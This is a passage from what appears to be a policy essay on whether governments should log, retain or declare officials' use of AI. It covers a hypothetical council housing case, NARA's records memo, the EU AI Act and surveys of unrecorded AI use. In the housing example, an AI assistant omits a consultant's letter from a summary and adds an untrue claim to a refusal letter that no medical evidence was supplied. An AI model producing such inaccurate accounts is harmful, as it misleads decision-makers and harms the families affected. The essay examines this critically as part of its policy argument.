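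The council could do the same with its summaries. It could take 200 files that contain a hospital letter and count how many of the AI summaries mention the letter, then how many times officers put it back in. If the assistant leaves out the letter in one file out of five, the first count would show it. The second would measure how often officers quietly correct the summaries, which worried Hopkins. I expect logs to be most useful for this kind of check, but the council would have to assign someone to read them.

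### First drafts of police reports

Whether to keep AI drafts is already a subject of dispute in American policing. Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells Draft One, a tool that turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Axon because the product did not keep the AI's original draft. Once the officer had finished editing, nobody could tell which sentences had come from the AI. Axon said it did not store drafts because doing so would create more disclosure work for police and prosecutors.

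California responded with Senate Bill 524, which became law in October 2025. An agency that uses AI to write an official report must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail identifying at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the draft. Utah's Senate Bill 180, from earlier the same year, requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they have checked the report, but it does not require the agency to keep the draft.

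Axon's concern is real. If the first draft describes the suspect reaching for a knife and the signed report does not, a defence lawyer will ask why, and the explanation may only be a transcription error. The camera recording also survives, so anyone can check the report against what people said. But the recording can't show whether the draft shaped the officer's account of things the camera missed. A court needs the draft to assess that, and the defence lawyer's question about the knife is a good reason to keep it.

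California's rule also requires little record-keeping. An agency that keeps the first draft and the final report can identify the edits by comparing them, without monitoring anyone's typing. The council could do the same by saving the original AI summary alongside the page the manager received. The rule suits police reports especially well because one tool produces one draft from one recording. Someone using AI in a word processor may ask for six versions and take a sentence from each, which makes it much less clear what the first draft was.

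### The National Archives memo

In the United States, the Federal Records Act determines whether a federal agency must keep any of this. The law applies to official records, meaning information that a public body must keep until a set time. The National Archives, which approves the schedules for destroying federal records, set out its view on 21 August 2026 in memo AC 11.2026, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

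Its starting point is that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Information becomes a record when an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and either preserves it or ought to preserve it, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains. The National Archives lists the circumstances that count:

- the agency used the material in official business;
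- somebody relied on it in making a decision;
- somebody circulated it to others;
- the agency integrated it into its systems;
- the agency controlled it;
- the agency has a business or legal need to keep it.

The memo gives these factors no weights and leaves each agency to apply them, but it offers two scenarios. In one, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI platform some questions and leaves its audit trail on in case she needs it. She then changes topic, uses none of the answers and shows them to nobody. Her questions and the platform's answers are probably not records. In the other, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. When its security staff suspect one employee of misusing resources, they extract that person's trail and use it to investigate, which makes the extracted trail a record.

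The reasoning is that a record is evidence of an agency's business, and a log nobody has consulted is not yet evidence of anything in particular. Offices treat telephone bills and door-entry data in much the same way. Still, this approach protects audit trails unevenly. A trail clearly becomes a record when the agency uses it against an employee, but it may have no protection when it is the only evidence of how a summary left out a citizen's medical letter, unless an official captures it for a purpose such as reviewing the case.

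The National Archives memo excludes AI software applications themselves from federal records, but what an official produces with them can be a record like anything else. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) blurs this distinction by reporting that uses of commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not federal records.

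Agencies do not have to keep every record for long, either. They may destroy a transitory record as soon as they have finished with it. A record is transitory if they need it for less than 180 days and do not need it to meet a legal or financial obligation. They may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. For other material produced with AI, the retention period depends on the type of document, and "the fact that AI was used is secondary".

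If the housing office belonged to a federal agency, the memo would probably apply as follows.

| Item | Likely status | When the agency could destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's request for a summary | A record if an agency system captured it and she used it for more than personal convenience | Probably once the summary exists |
| The summary as generated | Arguably a preliminary draft that nobody else saw | At any time, or once the corrected version exists |
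| The corrected summary | A record, because she circulated it and the manager relied on it | Disputable |
| The draft refusal letter | A record if she sent it to the manager | Probably once the manager signs the final letter |
| The signed letter | A record | When the schedule for case files allows |
| The Copilot audit trail | Not a record merely because the agency keeps it | At any time, unless somebody captures it for official business |

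The corrected summary is the difficult row. An agency could call it intermediary, since the officer used it to produce the letter, and delete it on the afternoon of the refusal. But the underlying rule, General Records Schedule 5.2, is narrower than the memo's one-line description. It excludes records that an agency needs as evidence of decision-making, and the summary surely qualifies because it is the only account of the case that the manager read. The memo also includes a reminder that agencies' policies must protect the rights of people affected by their actions. A careful records officer would keep the summary, but one who was in a hurry and had only the memo to hand might delete it.

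Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". Marcum (2026), sharing the piece on social media, took the memo to mean that prompts are records only if agencies keep them on their own systems, and noted that the public seemed to have had no chance to comment.

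The critics have found a real weakness. Whether prompts and outputs count as records depends largely on whether somebody saved them in an agency system, so an agency that saves less has fewer records to account for. Under the memo, material can be "appropriate for preservation" even where no policy covers it, but an official has to recognise such material before it disappears. The law is stricter about messages. The National Archives tells officials who conduct agency business from personal accounts that strict requirements apply, whereas under the memo an agency has not necessarily received text that ChatGPT or Claude passively retains.

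The criticism is weaker when applied to the whole memo. Officials have never had to keep every rough note, and a rule that treated each abandoned query as a federal record would make the important ones hard to find. The housing summary would count as a record as soon as the officer sent it. But the memo does not protect the earlier request and uncorrected output, which a reviewer needs to learn whether the error came from the person or the tool.

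Other American authorities ask for more. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), a memo dated 26 August, tells the owners of Army systems to keep all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. They must capture iterations and feedback as well as the final output. Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer who signed the memo, had told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI could save staff hundreds of hours of paperwork but that the Army had to protect the public's right to know. In North Carolina, the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* advises local officials that retention rules cover prompts as well as the text AI generates.

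The Army's memo requires system owners to keep everything as official records, but a few lines later it instructs them to identify which parts of each exchange qualify as official records and to document their reasons. Together, these instructions seem to mean that the Army should capture everything first and sort it afterwards. This avoids the main problem with the National Archives' approach, because nobody has to foresee which exchange will matter, but it creates a lot of sorting work.

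### What logging costs

Storage is the smallest part of the cost of logging AI use. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the US government in May 2026. If each made ten requests a day and each exchange took up five kilobytes, the text would total about 170 gigabytes a day, which would fit on a memory stick. Staff time is the expensive part, because someone has to decide how long to keep each exchange, find the right ones when a citizen asks, and remove other people's details before releasing them.

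Privacy is a harder problem because a full log duplicates the most sensitive parts of the file. The housing officer's exchange with the assistant contains a child's diagnosis and a family's debts. Once the council saves it, a second copy sits in a mailbox folder that caseworkers never see and may forget when they correct or delete the original. Google also stores Gemini Notebook sources and chat histories globally and does not let customers confine them to a region, which may rule the product out for some public bodies. In a single memo, the Army tells staff to minimise data collection and tells system owners to capture every exchange, without explaining how to do both.

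Staff also have reason to ask who will read the log. When Google (2025) extended its Gemini logs, it suggested that employers could use them to identify "power users" who might share their expertise with colleagues. A manager can use the same logs to find people who hardly use the tool, or to ask why someone needed four attempts at a simple letter. The National Archives' clearest example of an audit trail becoming a record is an investigation of an employee. Officers who expect this scrutiny may use AI on their own phones instead, where the log would miss it and the council would know less about what its staff do. A rule that reviewers may open logs to examine decisions, but not to rate individual performance, would reduce this risk if staff believed it would be followed.

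Finally, logging can make officials less candid. Officials use drafts to try out arguments that they later reject, and an official who expects to see a clumsy prompt in a newspaper may stop asking useful questions. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development raised a similar concern when it withheld more than 100 documents about the use of AI to identify regulations to change or remove. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the department argued that the privilege for internal deliberations covered prompts and "deliberative AI input".

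The concern about candour is an argument about disclosure, and an agency can keep a log without publishing it. Courts and auditors can sometimes examine material that the public cannot, but only if it still exists. The concern also applies more to some work than to other work. A policy adviser exploring options for a minister has a fair claim to some privacy while the options are open. A housing officer using AI to condense evidence about a family isn't weighing policy options, and it is hard to see how she would be less frank if the family could later see her request to the AI.

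These drawbacks favour a selective log over a complete one. For decisions that affect a person's rights, the council could keep the request, the original AI output and the version that reached the manager in the case file for as long as the family can challenge the refusal. It would not need to record the officer's typing, reading times or use of AI for unrelated emails. Even this log depends on her using the council's software. If she summarises the file with her own ChatGPT account, the council will have no record of it unless she reports it.

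## The case for requiring officials to declare AI use

A declaration is a statement by an official or agency that they used AI in a document or decision. A duty to declare would cover even a summary that a council officer makes with AI on her own phone, which the council's software cannot log.

The main argument for a duty to declare AI use is that people can contest only what they know about. The family in the housing file supplied most of its 60 pages, so nobody is better placed to notice that the one-page summary leaves out the consultant's letter. But they have no reason to ask for the summary if they don't know it exists. The disclaimer on Kémy Adé's refusal letter at least gave her lawyer a reason to ask what the officer had seen.

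Without a declaration, people have to guess whether officials used AI. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* reports that Thomas Elsbury, a British specialist in tax relief for research and development, suspected AI was involved in rejection letters from the tax authority, HMRC, because they were oddly uniform. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request about the compliance team's use of tools such as ChatGPT. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI* (2025), HMRC first confirmed it held relevant information but withheld it, arguing that release could harm tax collection. It later refused to confirm or deny any use, and the Information Commissioner supported the refusal. In 2025, more than a year and a half after the request, a tribunal overruled them both and ordered HMRC to disclose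 whether it had used AI. A one-line declaration in the letters would have given Elsbury that information at the start.

Supporters also expect that having to declare AI use will make officials notice it themselves. An officer in a hurry may not think of an AI summary as anything special. If she has to write "Copilot summarised this file and I checked it against the originals", she must at least consider whether she checked it.

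### Notes, registers and notices

An official can declare AI use on the document itself. The housing officer might write at the top of her summary, "Copilot drafted this from the application bundle. I checked the dates but not the medical evidence." The manager would then know that the medical evidence was unchecked, and could open the file. Such a note takes almost no effort to write, but it is lost as soon as someone copies the text into another document, and the family will see it only if they obtain the case file.

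An agency can instead list its tools in a public register. It might record that housing staff use Copilot to summarise applications, who supplies it and how staff check the results. Journalists and charities can use a register to find a practice worth investigating. But a register doesn't show which decisions involved a tool, so the family could not learn from it whether AI had summarised their file. An agency also can't list a tool it doesn't know about, such as ChatGPT on an officer's phone. It must also be willing to list the tools it does know about, and the Home Office had entered neither of its asylum tools in the British register.

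A specific notice to the person affected is the most useful declaration for challenging a decision. "We used Copilot to summarise your application for the manager who decided it, and you can ask for a copy" tells the applicant what to request before the deadline for a review. "We may use AI in processing applications" mainly protects the council. Existing laws and policies contain versions of all these declarations, but each has a threshold that AI drafting and summarising often do not meet.

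### The European Union's AI Act

The heaviest duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count social housing among these services. If the council were in the EU, a tool intended for evaluating housing applications would be classed as high-risk by default.

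The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online guide to the Act, sets out what the council would then have to do as a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation using a system. It would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A public authority must also check that the system is in the EU's database before using it. Deployers of Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people must inform those people. Because this duty covers systems that assist, it applies even though a manager signs the refusal.

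A system on the list can still escape these duties through Article 6(3). As the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out, a listed system is not high-risk where it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One of these conditions must apply:

- the system is intended for "a narrow procedural task";
- it is intended to improve "the result of a previously completed human activity";
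- it looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it is intended for "a preparatory task to an assessment" of a listed kind.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The company or body that supplies a system must document its reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, changes made in 2026 kept the duty to register but reduced the information required.

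The Commission's draft largely treats summarising as preparation. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits, because the handler "must review the relevant information in the reports before taking a decision". It also exempts a tool that summarises a conversation with an applicant, provided the handler was present and can check the result. The housing manager was not present for any such conversation and did not open the medical evidence, so the exemption would rest on a review she never carried out.

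The draft is stricter elsewhere. A tool may sort visa documents into fixed folders, but it loses this exemption if it hides documents or labels any of them "useful" or "less useful", because that is a value judgement. Summarising a 60-page file in one page involves the same judgement about every page. A summary that omits page 43 hides the consultant's letter as effectively as a filter would, so the visa and medical examples are hard to reconcile.

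The draft also distinguishes general legal information from advice on a case. A tool that refers an official to the relevant provisions can count as preparatory, but a chatbot that answers legal questions about one applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even if the official remains responsible for the decision. The Brazilian health office that asked its assistant legal questions without including personal details would probably be exempt under this distinction if it were in Europe.

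For an office assistant, the difficulty begins with classification, which depends on what the provider intends the system for. The European Commission proposes that a general-purpose tool will count as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Read literally, this could make Copilot or ChatGPT high-risk. A provider can avoid that result by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials, and the officer's summary is then a use the provider did not intend. A council that changes a tool's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties itself. Instructing all housing staff to summarise applications with Copilot might have this effect, but it is much less clear that one officer clicking a button would.

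None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Commission's classification guidelines are not binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemption means.

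Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required deployers to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists public administration and services among such matters, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission's guidelines on the article (European Commission, 2026) do not count professional correspondence or an organisation's internal texts as published. The rule can therefore cover a web page about a council's housing policy but not the summary or letter that decided a family's case.

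Published text also needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission interprets review as "deliberate examination of the substance" by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as a minimum. A spelling check or a cursory approval does not qualify, and the exception lapses if AI changes the substance after sign-off. A public safety warning written by AI and approved by an official before it goes out is one example that qualifies. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) planned to approve the content of these guidelines first and adopt them formally once every language version was ready. They apply only from formal adoption.

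This exception is a sensible version of the sign-off view, because it gives weight to examination as well as a signature. But it makes labelling awkward, since an agency that labels a report because the law requires it is close to admitting that nobody checked it properly. Agencies are also the first to judge whether their own checking was enough, and many will conclude that it was.

### Data protection law and government policies

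The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that makes such a decision must say so and give meaningful information about the logic involved. The housing manager made the decision herself, so it seems not to count as "solely" automated, and these rules would not apply.

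The EU's Court of Justice read the article more broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation from either company, since the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would deny having decided anything.

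The housing manager drew on the AI summary more strongly than many lenders draw on a score, because she read nothing else. But extending *SCHUFA* to the summary would be hard to justify, because a score is close to a decision, while the summary lists facts and leaves the conclusion to her. Britain has since replaced Article 22 in its own law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The family could argue that reading one page was not meaningful, though the manager did weigh what was on it.

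American federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's rights or access to housing. Agencies had a year to introduce the required safeguards, including an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. On a plain reading, the only document the manager read was a principal basis for her refusal. But an appeal is of little use to people who don't know AI was involved.

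Agencies apply the American test to planned "use cases", so a single summary may never be assessed. Shakir (2025), in *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, describes how this works at the US National Archives, where he is chief AI officer. A team reviews each use case, and in September 2025 the agency had none that it considered high-impact. Staff have an approved generative AI assistant, but they may not put personal information into it or use it for high-impact purposes without Shakir's approval, and a person must review everything it produces. Under these rules the housing officer could not have used the assistant to summarise the file. If she had done so anyway, the list of use cases would not have shown it.

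Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the lowest threshold. It defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Departments generally have to tell clients about such a system before a decision and explain the decision afterwards. The directive covers summaries used to determine eligibility, but not drafting.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for entries in a public register. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, through policy, not statute. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or have a "significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect". Councils can publish records voluntarily. An entry describes a tool in general, so even a complete one would not cover the family's own case.

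### The housing file under each rule

The table assumes that each rule binds the council and asks only whether its wording fits the two AI texts in the file.

| Rule | Operative words | Start date | One-page summary | Refusal letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | "materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | 2 December 2027 | Arguable. It looks preparatory, but the manager skipped the sources | Arguable. The manager had decided, but the assistant added a reason |
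| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | "published with the purpose of informing the public" | 2 August 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | May 2018 | Arguable, but weak even after *SCHUFA* | Not covered |
| US memo M-25-21 | "principal basis" | April 2025, with a year to add safeguards | Arguable, and strong if anyone assesses it | Probably not covered |
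| Canadian directive | "assists or replaces the judgment" | In force since 2019 | Covered | Not covered, as drafting |
| UK recording standard | "significant influence on a decision-making process" | Mandatory for departments since 2024 | Arguable | Probably not covered |

Only one cell in the table is a clear yes, and even the Canadian duty depends on someone proposing a system to assess. Most of the other rules also start with an organisation choosing a system, which does not happen with incidental AI assistance.

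The rules cover refusal letters least well because lawmakers treat drafting as a matter of presentation. In the housing letter, the assistant changed the substance by adding a claim that the family had supplied no medical evidence. The Commission's draft comes closest to dealing with this. It exempts a tool only if it does no more than refine finished human work, without changing anyone's rights or legal position.

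More fundamentally, most of these thresholds depend on how much the tool influenced the decision, which nobody can observe in a single case. The agency or provider must estimate this, and an officer who feels she made up her own mind will honestly conclude that the tool had little effect. Automation bias would make that conclusion least reliable in the cases that matter most.

A duty based on the task would be easier to follow. An officer may not know whether a summary materially influenced her manager, but she knows whether she used AI to summarise evidence about a person or to write the reasons for refusing them. Such a rule could exempt spelling correction and brainstorming, which would answer part of the objection that nobody can say what counts as using AI. It would also cover many summaries that made no difference to the decision, but that seems acceptable because the declaration takes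 one line.

### A tax judge's disclosure

The best example of a specific declaration was voluntary. In August 2025, Christopher McNall, a judge in the British tax tribunal, ended a ruling with a section on his use of AI. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the ruling as apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind.

The ruling is the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Eleven appeals concerned capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake before interest. The taxpayers wanted HMRC to hand over five categories of documents, some more than 20 years old. McNall had to decide only that request, not who owed tax, and both sides had agreed that he could do so without a hearing. He found HMRC's earlier search inadequate and ordered disclosure in four categories, narrowing two of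 them. He refused the fifth, which covered internal documents and correspondence with foreign tax authorities.

His declaration begins, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." He explained that the application was suitable for AI use because it was a discrete procedural matter. The parties' positions were entirely in their written submissions and other papers, he had heard no evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He cited a practice direction in which the head of the tribunals encourages judges to use available tools to produce decisions quickly.

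He then explained that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges can access through their own secure platform, so that the data they enter stays private. He used it "principally" to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research. He noted that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, but said it seemed appropriate here. He took full responsibility for the decision, writing that it "has my name at the end", and said that weighing the arguments and framing the order had been "entirely" his own work.

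A declaration need not weaken sign-off, as critics fear it will. McNall named the tool and the task he used it for, and still took responsibility for every word. The parties could also use this information to check the ruling's account of their arguments against their own submissions, and either side could apply for permission to appeal within 56 days.

McNall did not attach the summaries or his prompts to the declaration, and the word "principally" allows for other uses that he did not describe. The parties could only indirectly test his statement that the summaries were accurate, through the ruling, and they could not test his statement that the judgment was entirely his own. McNall could not fully test that either, because a summary can affect which points a reader thinks are important.

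He had also picked an easy case, in which experienced lawyers represented both sides and already knew what was in the papers. The housing family had no lawyer and did not know what the manager had read, so they needed a declaration more than the taxpayers did.

Press coverage can easily make a narrow declaration sound broader than it was. Irish Legal News reported that McNall had used AI to help draft the ruling. That is a fair reading of his first sentence, but the only task he specified was summarising documents.

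### What declaring costs officials

People seem to trust others less after learning that they used AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments comparing people who disclosed their AI use with people who did not. Those who disclosed it were trusted less, in settings that included a professor grading students' work. Wording the disclosure more softly did not remove the effect. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use.

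An official who reads this research may conclude that the safest course is to use AI and not declare it, if nobody is likely to find out. A voluntary rule would then penalise the officials who are open about their use. Officials who use an unapproved tool have another reason to keep quiet, because declaring it means admitting a breach. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting pilots avoid a penalty in many cases if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. A council that wants staff to declare their use of ChatGPT on personal phones would probably have to offer them similar protection.

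Labels affect how people judge the text itself as well as its author. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, cite experiments with German theses in which evaluators saw identical texts with different labels and favoured those labelled as human-written, even when the label was wrong. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain for *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*. An AI label made readers rate a headline as less accurate, whether the headline was true or false. Readers tended to assume that AI had written the entire headline without supervision.

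Some loss of trust may help a housing applicant. A family that trusts the refusal less and asks for the summary will find the missing letter. But the same label would also cast doubt on a careful decision that AI had improved, and the family might spend the review period challenging the use of AI instead of the reasons for the refusal.

An AI label can reduce readers' trust without making the text much less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave AI-written policy arguments to about 1,600 Americans. Some participants were told that the author was an AI, some were told that it was a human expert, and others saw no label. The messages changed people's views by about the same amount in every group. A manager who knows that Copilot wrote the page may therefore still believe that the arrears are £1,400.

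### What declaring changes in the editing

The experiment by Hazra and colleagues comes closest to the officer's own work, because it measured what people did to a text when they knew its source. The researchers gave authors with relevant expertise a research abstract to edit, written by either a person or AI, and paid them in a way that rewarded getting it accepted by a hypothetical conference. They told half the authors the source. Expert reviewers, who did not know the source, then accepted or rejected the edited versions.

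Authors who did not know the source edited AI abstracts less than human ones, often because they found the AI text more readable. Officials risk doing the same with a fluent AI summary. When authors knew the source, they edited both kinds of abstract by similar amounts, mostly because they edited the human-written ones less. Disclosure had only minor effects on how much they changed the AI text, so the result gives little support to the claim that declarations make people take more care with it.

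Other results were more favourable to declarations. In interviews, authors said they felt more accountable when they knew an abstract's source. When they knew an abstract was AI-generated, careful stylistic edits also improved its chance of acceptance. Reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether the original was written by a human or AI.

These findings give modest support to the idea that declaring AI use makes people pay closer attention. But people can feel accountable without finding errors, and polishing an abstract is a different task from checking a summary against a hospital letter. Participants also received a label from someone else, whereas the housing officer would have to write her own. A declaration that names the check, such as "I compared this with the medical evidence", might work better than one that names only the tool, because she would have to make the comparison or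 lie, though none of these experiments tested this.

### Standard labels for everyone

Supporters reply to the trust research that the penalty comes from labelling only some texts. A reader who sees a disclaimer on one letter assumes that people wrote the unlabelled ones unaided. If every decision letter had the same box, stating which tasks AI had performed or that it had performed none, an officer who honestly declared AI use would no longer stand out. Over time, readers would also learn what the box meant and find it no more worrying than a reference number.

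Standard wording should help with the misunderstanding that Altay and Gilardi found. The label "AI-generated" can lead people to imagine a machine deciding alone. "AI summarised your evidence; a manager decided" describes a smaller role and shows people which document to ask for. McNall's declaration explained AI's role in eight paragraphs, but a form could give most of that information in two lines.

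The reply makes sense in principle, but the evidence for it is weaker. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, and even when people already knew AI was involved. A legal duty alone may therefore not prevent the loss of trust. But the loss could still fade as people get used to seeing the same box on every letter for years, which a short experiment cannot reproduce.

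Any loss of trust from declaring AI use might fade because people stop reading the declarations. A disclaimer that appears on every letter, worded to cover every possible use, would not reduce trust in officials, but it would give applicants no information. Every decision can use the same form, but the officer should have to tick "summarised evidence" or "drafted reasons" for the case in front of her, and the system should not fill in the answer by default.

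The council could compare the ticked boxes with its Copilot logs and ask about any that did not match, but it would have no such check on an officer who used AI on her phone and ticked "none".

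## How much official work uses AI without a record

Whether to rely on sign-off, logs, declarations or tests depends partly on how common unrecorded AI use is. If only one officer uses AI on her phone and ticks "none" on her declaration, the council can treat it as a disciplinary matter. But if a third of her colleagues do the same, many of the council's declarations are false and its Copilot logs cover only part of the AI use.

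Nobody appears to have measured unrecorded AI use directly. Researchers have counted public employees who use AI at all, those who use tools their employer has not approved, and those who opened ChatGPT on a work computer. None of these counts measures the share of decisions in which AI was used without a record, and some are poor proxies for it.

### What employees report

Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask employees about their own use of AI. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports that 43% of US public-sector employees told the polling company Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that they used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17% in the second quarter of 2023 and 28% a year later. The 43% includes 21% who used it daily or several times a week.

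In a later wave, Gallup asked employees how often they used AI as part of their role, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Someone who had ChatGPT reword three emails in a year would count. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports newer Gallup figures for all American workers, of whom 52% used AI at work in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% used it daily. The public-sector share has probably risen too.

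The research company Public First got a much higher number. Its *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) reports that 74% of public servants across ten countries use AI. Public First produced the index for a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, and Google sponsored it. According to its *Methodology*, 3,335 people, about 300 in each country, answered between 15 November and 5 December 2025. They came from online panels whose members opt in for a small payment. The *Methodology* does not include the survey questions.

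The two surveys differ even for the United States in the same quarter. Public First reports that 76% of American public servants use AI in their personal lives and that 72% of those also use it at work, so at least 55% use it at work, compared with Gallup's 43%. People who join online panels are probably more comfortable with software than the average employee, and only 13% of Public First's respondents had frontline jobs. Google also sells AI tools to governments, and the index advises governments to give staff such tools quickly. Gallup's figure is therefore safer to use for the United States.

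Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of professionals use AI tools their organisation "hasn't sanctioned, in ways it can't see". Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) reports that the survey took place in March and April 2026 and covered 1,816 people in 62 countries, working in law, tax, audit, compliance and similar fields. Most officials do other kinds of work, so the figure may not apply to them.

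*Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that the share was about 27% for government professionals. The article, published by Thomson Reuters, does not give the number of government respondents. If there were 200, sampling error alone would allow anything from 21% to 33%. Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to these professions, so it benefits if employers worry about unapproved ones.

Surveys by security and monitoring companies deserve even less weight. Butler cites several, including one from UpGuard, which monitors cyber risk. These companies sell products to address shadow AI, and the figures Butler takes from them describe employees or companies in general, not officials.

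Only one of these surveys asked about decisions. The Public Service Association, a New Zealand union, surveyed 900 members, apparently in 2025. The NZ Herald reports that 55% said their workplace used AI and 94% described their own use as self-initiated rather than required by a work process. Only 7% said they used AI or automated decision-making to inform decisions. That figure may include the use of systems their employers had adopted, and it probably leaves out officers who summarise files with AI but consider that paperwork.

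| Survey | Respondents and date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, from Makridis | US public-sector employees, October to December 2025 | Using AI at least a few times a year | 43% |
| Public First | 3,335 public servants in ten countries, November to December 2025 | Using AI | 74% |
| Thomson Reuters | 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, March to April 2026 | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | 34% (27% in government) |
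| New Zealand union, from the NZ Herald | 900 members, apparently 2025 | Using AI or automated decision-making to inform decisions | 7% |

### From users to decisions

Figures on general AI use do not measure how often AI is used in official decisions. They count a press officer who polishes a newsletter with AI the same as a housing officer who uses it to summarise medical evidence. They can also miss people who rely on AI output, since a housing manager who read only an AI summary could truthfully tell Gallup that she never uses AI.

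Suppose 20% of a council's caseworkers use AI and everyone handles the same number of cases. If those caseworkers use it in one case out of ten, AI plays a part in 2% of the council's cases. If they use it in every case, the figure is 20%. A survey that only counts users would give 20% either way.

Approved use can go unrecorded too, so in an office where nobody has to save AI output or note its use on the case file, nearly all AI use may go unrecorded. The surveys are good evidence that AI use is now ordinary in government office work, but much weaker evidence of how often officials use it in decisions about individual people.

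### Interviews, licences and inventories

Interviews are better for learning why staff use unapproved tools than for counting how many do. Mikalef and colleagues interviewed 31 public servants and experts between March and November 2025 for a study the Joint Research Centre published in June 2026. They chose people with experience of generative AI, many of them from projects to introduce it, so percentages from this group would not apply to civil servants in general.

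Staff used commercial tools partly for convenience and partly because some administrations offered no tool of their own, so staff there relied on personal accounts. One data scientist, who was well placed to judge, suspected that "grey area use" of commercial tools was "very significant". The same study cites a survey by the centre from early 2024, in which 30% of public managers used ChatGPT or something similar and another 44% planned to.

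Employers can count licences and active users more exactly. Helsinki, one of the eight administrations, ran a Copilot trial with 860 employees. Licence counts show how many people could use a tool, and active-user counts show how many did. Neither count covers personal accounts. They also don't show what people used the tool for, and nor does the British business department's dashboard.

Official inventories count planned uses of AI rather than the people who use it. In 2026, 59 New Zealand public bodies reported 545 AI use cases, up from 272 reported by 70 bodies the year before, according to the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. Of the 545, 167 were in operation, three times as many as a year earlier.

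Twice as many entries from fewer organisations suggests real growth in the uses that agencies know about. But one entry could cover either Copilot for a whole ministry or a pilot with six people. An inventory, like a public register, also leaves out tools the agency doesn't know about, and almost all the use the union's members reported was their own idea.

### The Victorian child protection case

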